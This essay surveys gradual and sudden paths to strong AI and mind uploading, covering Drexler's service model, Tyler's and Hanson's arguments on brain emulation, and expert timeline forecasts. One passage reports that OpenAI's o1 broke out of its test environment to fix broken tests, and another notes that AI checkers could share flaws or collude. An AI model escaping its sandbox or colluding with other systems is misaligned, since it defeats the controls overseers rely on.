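# Gradual and Sudden Paths to Capable AI and Mind Uploading, and Forecasts of When Strong AI Will Arrive

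## Strong AI, the singularity and mind uploading defined

Forecasters use "strong artificial intelligence" to mean machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas. People have been predicting its arrival since at least the 1960s, and they have disagreed about the route as much as about the date. There is a similar dispute about mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer. Both disputes are usually about whether the change will be gradual or sudden, but people use "gradual" and "sudden", like most of the field's other terms, to describe several different disagreements.

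### Strong AI and artificial general intelligence

In an August 2005 essay for *Forbes*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil defined "strong AI", in the sense forecasters use, as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" (extract in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, 2005). In the same essay, he defined its opposite, narrow AI, as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds people at specific tasks, such as routing a phone call or landing an aeroplane (quoted in Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence*, 2005).

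Philosophers use "strong AI" to mean something else. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) contrasted two views of what computers can tell us about the mind. On the weak view, a computer is a powerful tool for testing ideas about thinking. On the strong view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and literally understands things. Searle attacked the strong view with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to give back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. If the rules are good enough, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still understands nothing of the story. Since he has done everything a computer running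 the program would do, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

Critics at Berkeley replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese.

Forecasts of strong AI hardly depend on whether Searle or his critics are right, because they concern what machines will be able to do. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. On his view, a machine could do every job a human can do and still have no mind. His question matters much more for uploading, because anyone considering the procedure would want to know whether the result will be conscious.

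Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, overlaps heavily with strong AI as forecasters use the term. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use "AGI" for systems that can do most paid work, in many different fields, at least as well as people do. They also list rival definitions, which differ considerably in how demanding they are. "High-level machine intelligence", common in expert surveys, requires a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A stricter definition requires it to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another approach scores machines on ten areas of human cognition. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and long-term memory was among the weak points of the systems rated. "Transformative AI" means AI that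 changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of how its abilities compare with those of humans.

Dates also depend on which stage a forecaster has in mind. A capability may exist inside one company well before it appears in widely used products, and may appear in those products well before anyone can measure its effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both predictions could be right.

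### Three meanings of the singularity

The term "the singularity" is even less precise. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, found an early use of the word by John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who spoke in the 1950s of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. The term's current meanings come from three later writers, who each used it differently.

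In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. The definition doesn't specify how people would build the first such machine, though Good believed they would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

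Vinge took over Good's runaway and put the weight on prediction. For him the singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause is intelligence greater than human, and without that, he wrote, we would get only a glut of technical riches. He compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. He also listed four ways it might come about:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
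- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first of these is an AI project in the usual sense. In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained why he chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

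Vinge describes the singularity as a point, but Kurzweil (2005) describes it as a period. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines it as a time when technical change becomes so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he expects people to merge with their technology. He attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next.

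The singularity Kurzweil describes is not a literal mathematical singularity. He illustrates the term with the function y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y passes every finite limit. It is 10 when x is 0.1, and 1,000 when x is 0.001. Exponential growth, such as y = 2^t, doubles with every unit of time t but has a finite value at every date. The same is true of the "double exponential" growth that Kurzweil sees in some technologies, where the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. He acknowledges that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture". The break exists for people who cannot keep up with the change, and he expects that those who have merged with their machines will be able to.

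Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who counts himself in Good's camp, argued on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that the modest versions of Kurzweil's, Vinge's and Good's ideas support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong form of Vinge's idea, that nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's, that progress speeds up once those minds do the research. Kurzweil's timetable depends on smooth trends continuing, so it cannot be freely combined with the other two ideas.

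Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In his 2005 slides, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and may have no agreed beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs. Many writers now call the two kinds "slow" and "fast." An intelligence explosion need not mean a fast takeoff, since a feedback loop can start weakly and take years to build up.

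### Emulation, simulation and uploading

One proposed route to strong AI is to copy the human brain, which is called whole-brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation can use any method that produces the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation produces those outputs by reproducing the original's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail.

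Their example is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A diary records so little that a great many different brains could have produced it, and the text cannot determine which one did.

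Nobody yet knows what level of detail a faithful copy of a brain needs. Modellers might stop at neurons and the connections between them, or go down to single molecules. A connectome maps which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, but it does not by itself show how often each neuron fires or how its connections behave. The term "whole brain" also has no standard meaning. Zanichelli and colleagues use it for models that include at least 90 percent of the neurons in the original. They measure faithfulness separately, so a model can count as an emulation and still be a poor one.

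Mind uploading is supposed to preserve a particular person. A working emulation of a human brain would count as strong AI if it had the full range of human ability, whether or not it was a continuation of anyone. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes several uploading procedures in *Mind Uploading*, two of which matter most here.

In scan-and-copy, technicians freeze the brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording the neurons and how they connect. They then load the results into a computer model and run it. In gradual replacement, a tiny device attaches to a single neuron, learns to imitate its behaviour and connections, and then takes over its function. The device repeats this with one neuron after another until no biological neurons remain. The process might take hours or years, and in principle the person could stay awake and notice nothing.

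Either procedure destroys the original brain, even if it does so gradually. Leaving the brain intact would require a scanner that could record the activity of individual neurons and synapses, the junctions between them, from outside a living brain. Chalmers saw no prospect of such technology in the near future.

### What "gradual or sudden" can mean

Arguments over gradual and sudden change can be about any of three questions. The first is whether engineers might assemble capable AI from partial tools, each useful by itself, or whether it might arrive as a whole mind. The second is whether ability rises smoothly or jumps as machines approach human level. The third is whether a person's mind could move to a computer bit by bit or in one step. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

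Gradual development of AI could still lead to a sudden jump in progress. For years, separate tools for writing code, designing experiments and checking results might make human researchers somewhat faster. Once the last missing tool arrived, the collection could do AI research without waiting for people, and progress would leap. Sarma and colleagues review a milder version of this scenario, a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which partial automation already speeds up research. As a result, the time between AI that helps a little and AI that can replace human researchers may be a few years rather than decades.

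Brain copying can reverse the pattern, because its methods improve step by step but the human-level product would appear all at once, at the end. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Models of worms and flies have scientific uses along the way, but a map of half a human brain does not do half a person's work. Even the finished product need not bring sudden change. Vinge mentions, as a far-fetched possibility, a human-equivalent mind on hardware too weak to run it at normal speed, a being "who was literally slow". Such a mind would change little until faster computers came along.

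Gradual or sudden technological progress could lead to either gradual or one-step uploading. Decades of work on scanners could end in a one-step copy of a person, and a sudden leap in AI could produce devices that replace someone's brain neuron by neuron over a year. Still, the path to strong AI and the form of uploading can affect each other's likelihood. Anyone who expects the first strong AI to be a scanned human brain has reason to expect one-step uploading too, because the same scan could serve for both.

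There are four positions on the route to strong AI. On one view, capable AI develops gradually, as software tools take over one task after another. Supporters of brain copying expect an emulated human brain to run on a computer before anyone works out how to write an equally capable program from scratch. Those who follow I. J. Good expect a sudden jump once AI can do the work of improving AI. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* he still forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

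## The case for building capable AI one tool at a time

The gradual route to strong AI starts from products that already exist. A company writes software that does one job well enough for someone to pay for it, then uses the money and know-how to automate the next job. Some of the new tools help build others. If this continued long enough, software could do every intellectual task that people can, without anyone having to copy a brain or invent a complete artificial mind.

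Two writers have argued at length for building capable AI one tool at a time. Tim Tyler, who writes about machine intelligence, criticized the rival approach of copying the brain. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, explained how a collection of tools could amount to general intelligence. They were right about a good deal, but Drexler expected many separately built tools, and the industry has mostly moved to single models that do many jobs.

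### Tyler's argument against brain copying

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler disputes the forecast that technicians will scan a person's brain and run it on a computer before anyone builds an intelligent machine by other means. He does not object to researchers looking to the brain for hints.

His best argument is that sales of a flawed software tool can fund its improvement, while a flawed brain emulation probably couldn't be sold at all. He calls brain emulation "a technology which doesn't work - and so which has no applications". A translation program that garbles a third of its sentences still helps a reader who only wants the gist, but a brain model with a third of its connections wrong would probably be useless as a worker. Brain emulation therefore depends on people willing to fund it for decades without a product.

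Tyler is right about customers, but he underrates other sources of funding. Neuroscientists have their own reasons for mapping brains, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen steeply even though no one sells emulated workers. Brain copying can advance on research grants, but without the money that a profitable industry reinvests.

Supporters of brain copying, including the economist Robin Hanson, compare it to running old software on a new computer. Someone can play a 1980s game on a modern laptop without understanding how the game works, by running an unchanged copy on an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine's processor. In the same way, a team that could model neurons accurately could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, because a scan of the brain would supply the arrangement of neurons that does the thinking.

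Tyler replies that the comparison misplaces the complexity. Writing an emulator makes sense because the old software is much more complicated than the processor it ran on. He thinks the reverse is true of brains. Their large-scale structure mostly organises itself as intricate cells grow and respond to their surroundings, so most of the complexity comes from the cells and the environment. A brain modeller would have to reproduce the cells, which correspond to the emulator, the supposedly easy part. Brains also have no clear boundary between program and machine.

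This weakens the comparison but doesn't show that brain copying is impractical. The machinery inside a cell matters only if it affects the signals the cell sends. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson argues that emulating a biological signal processor requires only its key signals and the way each part turns inputs into outputs, which is typically a tiny fraction of its physical detail. His evidence was the 200,000 people then using artificial ears. The example supports Tyler's case nearly as well, since an artificial ear is an engineered device that leaves out most of the biology. An ear is also much simpler to replace than a cortex.

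Tyler concedes that an emulation would have the clear advantage of arriving already educated. But he answers that training takes years only when a machine has to learn by moving a body around the real world. He says a machine can often learn much faster when the lessons are on the internet or in a virtual world. This was a good guess, since large language models learned from more written text than any person could read in a lifetime.

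Some of Tyler's other objections concern whether anyone would want an emulated brain. He asks who would buy a toilet-cleaning robot whose ambition is to emigrate to Australia and become a television star. He adds that human minds get angry and have breakdowns, which makes them a poor choice for powerful machines. These objections are reasons to expect weak demand, but they don't bear on how hard it would be to copy a brain. Tyler also suspects that interest in emulation is mainly a public relations exercise by companies and enthusiasts, but the method could still work even if he is right about their motives.

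### Birds, submarines and minds

Tyler argues more generally that engineers rarely copy living things in detail. People learned to fly without scanning a bird, made water filters without scanning a kidney, and built the Hoover Dam without copying beavers. Helicopters are not much like birds, and submarines don't look much like fish. He thinks it would be odd if intelligence were the exception.

The examples do show that a machine can perform a function without copying the organ that performs it in nature. Birds' wings generate lift, and once engineers understood lift well enough, they could produce it with a rigid wing and a propeller, without feathers. If thinking depends on similar general principles, a machine could use them without neurons.

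But flight was an unusually easy goal to describe. Engineers could describe a machine that stays up and goes where the pilot steers it without mentioning birds, which were only one solution to the problem. People want many things from an intelligent machine that they can't describe without mentioning humans. A good assistant has to know what a request means in a particular social setting and what its employer would find rude, so humans are part of the definition of the problem it has to solve.

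Tyler's list also leaves out cases where people do copy wholesale, such as sound recording, which reproduces a great singer's performance without anyone having to understand what makes it great. Copying is attractive exactly when there is no theory to work from, which is the main reason to take brain emulation seriously. A designed mind might be far cheaper to build than a copied one and still arrive later if working out the design took several centuries. Tyler says it is "pretty clear" to him that designing intelligence is the simpler task, but he doesn't estimate how long it would take to understand what to design, and one can't infer that from the flight examples.

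Developers eventually trained artificial neural networks, which resemble brain tissue only loosely, to predict what people write. This approach fits neither the aircraft analogy nor the recording analogy very well, because developers neither found a theory of intelligence comparable to the theory of lift nor scanned brains. The networks imitate human behaviour without reproducing its causes in the brain, which makes them closer to simulation than to emulation. Tyler was right that capable machines would not need a scanned brain, but less right in expecting them to be unlike us. Chatbots explain, joke and argue in recognisably human ways because they learned from human writing.

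Tyler also assumes that buyers want machines that complement people. He writes that machines have so far mostly made up for human weaknesses, and that economic pressure to avoid competing directly with humans will keep the first powerful machines doing the same. He named search-engine companies, hedge funds and the US National Security Agency among the organisations best placed to build intelligent machines, and said that such buyers would want something enormous with superhuman abilities, not a human-sized mind in need of a body. This was a shrewd guess about who would pay, as Google became one of the leading developers and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

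The premise looks doubtful. A firm that will pay for a machine to help its translators will also pay for one that replaces them, if it translates well enough. Developers now sell systems for programming, writing and answering customers, which people already do well. Tyler's case for building AI one tool at a time does not need the premise, though, because a tool that replaces a worker at one task also earns money.

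### How a collection of services could be general

Unlike Tyler, Drexler (2019) explains how a growing stock of useful machines would become generally capable. He calls his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) and presents it in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Sotala (2020) gives a tighter definition, under which an AI system counts as a service only if there are limits on what it delivers, how long it takes and what resources it uses. The system's knowledge doesn't have to be limited. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translator might draw on history, psychology, chemistry and engineering, but it would use this knowledge to turn one text into another and then stop.

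Rohin Shah explains in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of AI services can take on any task, even if each service is narrow. Almost everything people do counts as a task, including creating a new service. When a task comes up that no service covers, a service-creating service can train a system for it or combine existing services. Drexler (2019) wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", fills the role of the "G" in AGI, for "general".

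He expects automated research to lead there, and his argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research and development.

The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler introduces as a hypothesis. Anyone who doubts that piecemeal automation will ever reach the hardest tasks can reject that premise. The argument is more useful as a conditional. If piecemeal automation can reach even the hardest tasks, then AI can speed up its own development without anything more, such as a machine that rewrites itself.

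Drexler makes this plausible by dividing AI research into separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, setting benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks depend on one another only loosely, and none requires competence at everything. By the time of his report, researchers had already used machine learning to discover better network designs and training settings. People still had to decide what range of designs to search, and he thought this would require human insight for some time. As automation spread, people would move from technical work to describing what they wanted and judging the results. The outcome would be I. J. Good's feedback loop spread over many systems, in which one system builds another, people test it, and the tested version goes into use.

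His model also separates learning from doing, which in humans go together, as when a surgeon learns by operating. A released program can stay fixed while its developers train a successor elsewhere, using records from every copy in use. Suppose a driving system needs a million hours of experience. One car would take a million hours to collect them, while a thousand cars would take a thousand hours each. In general, N cars reduce both the time and each car's share of the training cost to 1/N of what they would be for one car. If an unfamiliar situation requires advice from a human, only one car has to receive it, and the rest can learn from the answer. Machines that learned only from their own experience, as people mostly do, could not compete with machines that shared it.

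Someone or something would still have to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests a method that was already common in machine learning. A neural network turns every task and every service into a list of numbers, which fixes its position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so that similar things end up close together. One standard measure of closeness for two such lists, **a** and **b**, is the cosine of the angle between them:

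cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity between a request's vector and a service's vector is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for two directions picked at random in a space with many dimensions. A request goes to the services with the highest scores. If no service scores well, there is a gap for the service-creating service to fill. Online shops were already matching customers' queries to products this way, in databases of about a billion items.

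Drexler would count such a pool of services as general, high-level AI if, between them, the services could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, hold a general-purpose conversation about what the user wanted, discuss and carry out designs for spacecraft and self-driving cars, and automate the development of the next generation of AI. He thought AI could reach this level without a technological discontinuity. In his view, a single, self-modifying agent with its own goals would add "no compelling value", since the services could already do whatever people wanted it for. He still expected people to build such an agent eventually unless someone prevented it, because many have long dreamed of doing so and the services would make it easier.

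### Do separate tools add up?

Matching a task to a specialist works well if the task falls within one specialty. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that the most valuable tasks do. He wrote his critique after several months of conversations with Drexler, and he accepts much of Drexler's model. He expects AI services to be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system surpasses humans at nearly everything. For example, software might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to do most of their work, without understanding law as they do.

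Ngo's main objection is that many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. While writing his critique, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on his wider knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold it while another wrote the essay.

Drexler points to human organisations, which do things no individual can. A company that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers and financial managers. It would gain little by merging their daily work, and the people who coordinate them need only a limited share of what each knows. This description is fair, but every one of those employees is already a general intelligence. The chemist can read an email from the finance department, see why it matters and explain the problem in ordinary language. A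 reaction-predicting program and a bookkeeping program would have no such shared language or understanding, so the success of companies doesn't show that narrow components would cooperate as well.

Machine learning provides better evidence for Drexler's view. In 2017 researchers built a translation system with thousands of small, initially identical networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, each network came to specialise in particular features of grammar or meaning, though the researchers hadn't assigned these specialities. The design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity.

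So division of labour helps even in a task that looks indivisible. Ngo can accept this, because he objects only to modules whose roles and connections people have to specify, or at least understand. Systems trained end to end, from raw input to final result, were already beating systems assembled from hand-designed parts, and he thinks this is because people aren't clever enough to know what the best parts would be. In the translation system, one training process produced both the specialists and the arrangement between them. Ngo observes that if such internal divisions count as services, then so do the lobes of the human brain, and the word no longer describes anything different from a unified mind.

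He also argues that people use the same few faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service, a medical service and a research service all need to read, remember and reason, building those abilities three times is wasteful. Drexler doubted that these abilities could be shared very widely. Training a system on one video game often failed to help it with a similar one, so he saw little reason to train a single undifferentiated system to both make witty conversation and drive a car. He found it difficult to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean for the full range of human knowledge.

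One of Drexler's own examples weakens his argument here. A system trained only on roads will seldom see a child run after a ball, although this happens all the time in playgrounds. Drexler's remedy is a separate component that has learned about human behaviour in many settings. This works because the component was trained broadly, but that is just as good a reason to train one system on both roads and playgrounds.

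Finally, Ngo thinks that coordinating many services to handle new tasks would take a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow a complicated plan over a long period. A coordinator with those abilities would look a lot like the general agent that Drexler hoped to do without. Ngo guesses Drexler would answer that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. Only experience could show whether such a coordinator would perform as well as one trained as a whole.

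### Would autonomous agents displace tools?

A related dispute is about how much people should leave to the machine. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern distinguishes tools, which work out an answer and show it to a person, from agents, which act on the answer themselves. Google Maps suggests a route, and the user drives. A self-driving car takes its passenger to the destination, which is what the passenger wanted.

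Gwern expects agents to win on speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that the slowest step limits how much a process can speed up. If a human accounts for a fraction h of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person's approval can at most double its speed, while a competitor that doesn't wait for approval has no such limit.

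People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans picked from moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. By then, people contributed mostly by preparing the openings.

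Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and when to stop. A medical trial that checks its results as they come in, for example, may reach an answer with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so function as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. It also compares the best possible systems of each kind, while a buyer has to choose between existing systems, given their actual prices and failures.

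These arguments are strong objections to a plan to keep AI purely advisory. They are weaker objections to Drexler's position, because he allowed services to be agents as long as their tasks were limited. A chess program, for example, acts on its own but only plays chess. Drexler accepted machine control of split-second decisions. In strategic planning, he thought quality mattered more than speed, so senior people could keep the final say without losing much. Ngo is less sure they would keep it, because a company has no reason to employ a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out. The narrow systems might then merge into one that runs the firm with a goal such as maximising shareholder value.

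Events have supported Gwern's view on the commercial question. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are trying to make their models act as agents because it makes business sense and users want it. The same page recalls that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The book warns against building superhuman AI, and stressing such episodes helps its case, but the companies' own products support the claim about demand.

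### One model, many jobs

Drexler published his report shortly before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model. Within a few years, developers had largely stopped training a new system for each language task. Instead, they trained one large network, now called a foundation model, on a very broad collection of text, then adapted it to particular jobs with a little extra training or just written instructions.

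*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, uses invented figures to show why this changes the economics. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, companies would begin with the most profitable task and work slowly down the list. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and a hundred cost $1.099 trillion instead of $100 trillion. Companies would spend almost all of the money before the first sale, and nearly every task after that would be cheap to automate.

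This affects how gradual the tool-by-tool route would be. Hanson has long asked how "lumpy" AI progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few big improvements rather than many small ones (Bergal 2019). He expected mostly small ones, and in an interview with Bergal he put human-level AI at least a century away. If tasks share most of their costs, automation could come in one big lump even though nobody has built a mind that improves itself. However, the numbers are made up and based on the assumption that a model is either general or not. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* acknowledges that GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more general than GPT-3. Each was good enough for some uses before the next one existed, so in practice the large cost was spread over several models, with revenue coming in between them.

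By 2026 the leading general models can translate, write programs, analyse documents and hold a conversation. Developers sell these models as chat assistants and as agents that search the web, run code and operate other software. Developers also run copies of a model in teams, where one copy may plan the work, others do parts of it, and another checks the results.

The tool-by-tool view has held up well where it disagreed with the case for brain copying. Useful products paid for better ones, and no one had to scan a brain. Drexler also correctly forecast that neural networks would use conventional software much as people do, that users would work with the underlying systems through a conversational one, and that there would be many AI systems rather than one huge one. As he expected, AI systems now do part of the work of developing AI, within an ordinary process of building, testing and release.

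Drexler was wrong about what the parts would be. He thought services as different as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design would, or readily could, be substantially distinct systems. For a wide range of office and research work, they are now different uses of the same model. Ngo's argument about shared faculties explains this better than anything in Drexler's report. Some systems are still specialised, though often to save money. A large general model is expensive to run, so a company that only needs translation has reason to cut it down to a smaller model that only translates. For a job like a chief executive's, where almost any knowledge might matter, the savings would not be worth the lost knowledge.

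The change also weakens one advantage that Drexler claimed for services. He wanted independent systems to propose, criticise and test one another's work, and he considered diversity among them essential because systems that differ are less likely to share a mistake or collude. A planner, a worker and a checker adapted from the same foundation model are not independent in this way, because all three may inherit any flaw in it. Buying the checker from a different company would help, but few companies can afford to train a leading model.

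## The case that a copied human brain will come first

Robin Hanson, the economist who compares brain copying to running old software on an emulator, came to the idea because, after nine years of AI research, he thought that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If so, computers would match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think like a person. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) suggested that people would run copies of existing minds on those computers.

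### Porting a mind

In Hanson's method, neuroscientists would pick out small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and work out how each kind changes state when signals reach it. A model of one person's brain would combine these rules with a scan of every unit's state and connections. If the rules were good enough, the model would respond to the world much as the person did.

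He had two reasons to expect that such rules exist. Physics and chemistry act locally, so a unit responds only to what reaches it. Brains also keep working through small disturbances, such as a fever or a cup of coffee, so they can't depend on the exact position of every molecule.

Hanson compares this to "porting" software, or moving it to a new language or machine. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan (*When Simulations Replace Reality*), he said that porting a brain would require cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a signal-processing model of every kind of brain cell. He thought all three would probably be ready within roughly a century. By the time of the interview, he was calling the copies "ems" and had written a book about the economy they would create, *The Age of Em* (2016).

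Hanson's argument is about which technology comes first. Emulation could take a century, or even three hundred years, and still come first if ordinary AI took four hundred. His case therefore needs evidence that progress toward ordinary AI is very slow.

### Hanson's poll of AI researchers

Most of Hanson's evidence came from an informal poll. At an AI conference in 2012, he guessed that the work he knew best had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question and added their answers to his blog post *AI Progress Estimate*. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10 percent for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20 percent for language processing, and Wendy Hall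 less than 1 percent for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, the kind of problem found in timetabling, had passed human level twenty years earlier.

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/f years at that pace, or 200 years if f is 10 percent and 400 years if f is 5 percent. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore estimated that ordinary AI would take two to four centuries.

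The calculation depends on the assumption of a constant pace, and the later answers cast doubt on it. The research group AI Impacts lists them in a table in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated). Up to 2014, only one expert, who worked on robotic grasping, reported acceleration. Three of the five experts Hanson added in 2015 and 2016 reported it, and all three said it had happened within the previous five years.

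It is also unclear how progress in the subfields translates into progress toward human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* points out that AI might count as general after only a few subfields reach human level, and that some important subfields might not exist yet. Hanson asked about fields as people had defined them twenty years before, so that nobody could pick out successes in hindsight. This was sensible, but it left out large language models, which span most of the fields on his list.

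By late 2026 the centuries-long forecast looks badly out of date. In 2016 Henry Kautz said that language research had come 10 percent of the way in twenty years, though he had noticed it speeding up. At a constant pace, the next ten years would have added 5 percentage points, but large language models were a far bigger advance. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a review of the year's evidence by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes a description of programming as a profession "being dramatically refactored". The review also finds no clear evidence that settles the debate over whether AGI will come soon. Hanson could still be right about the order, but only if software stays short of human level until brains can be copied.

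Few leading AI researchers shared his expectation. Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 study guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, 46 percent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence included whole-brain emulation, but none of the most-cited AI authors who answered did.

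### The 2008 roadmap

Hanson's essay said little about the engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, covered it at length, and Bostrom's later book follows the same three steps:

1. Scanning. Microscopes record the brain's structure in enough detail. Some microscopes can already show single atoms, which is far finer than necessary, so the difficulty is covering a whole brain at a useful speed.
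2. Translation. Software turns the images into a model, by tracing each neuron, finding its synapses and working out how each part behaves.
3. Simulation. A computer with enough memory and speed runs the model and connects it to a body, real or virtual.

Bostrom thought that steady progress could supply all three. He and Sandberg saw this as an advantage over AI, where nobody could measure how far away success was. They set a definite target for emulation: "a 1-to-1 model where all relevant properties of a system exist", as quoted by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum in *Everything and More*.

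The difficulty is deciding what counts as "relevant". The roadmap describes several levels of detail. A fairly coarse model would include the connections between neurons and a simple rule for when each one fires. A finer one would track the electrical state of different parts of each cell's membrane, or the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals between cells. The physicist Richard Jones argues that a faithful copy would have to go down to single molecules, which makes the project infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom thought some of the intermediate levels were the most plausible.

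The choice of level could move the date by decades. Suppose a finer model needs a thousand times as much computation, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. That takes about ten doublings, so the hardware would arrive about twenty years later. Faster computers can't make up for an incomplete scan, however, because they can't recover data about a chemical that the scanner failed to record.

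### Why this route could end suddenly

Tyler pointed out that a flawed emulation would have almost no commercial value, and Hanson expected early models with an important detail wrong, such as the hormonal control of emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. A working model, however, would be ready for skilled work at once. A comment in the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* discussion compares this to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps in a locked store nearby. People might get better at picking locks for years without obtaining any nanotechnology, and then get all of it in one day.

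Copying would multiply the effect. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who will agree to be copied if the copy can earn enough to pay for its computer and body and still find life worth living. Investors can lend the money for the hardware, since the copy will start work already trained. Making another copy is profitable as long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept. Their wages soon fall to about the lowest that any such upload will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers may then be copies of one person. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build computers for them, while human populations grow slowly because children take years to raise.

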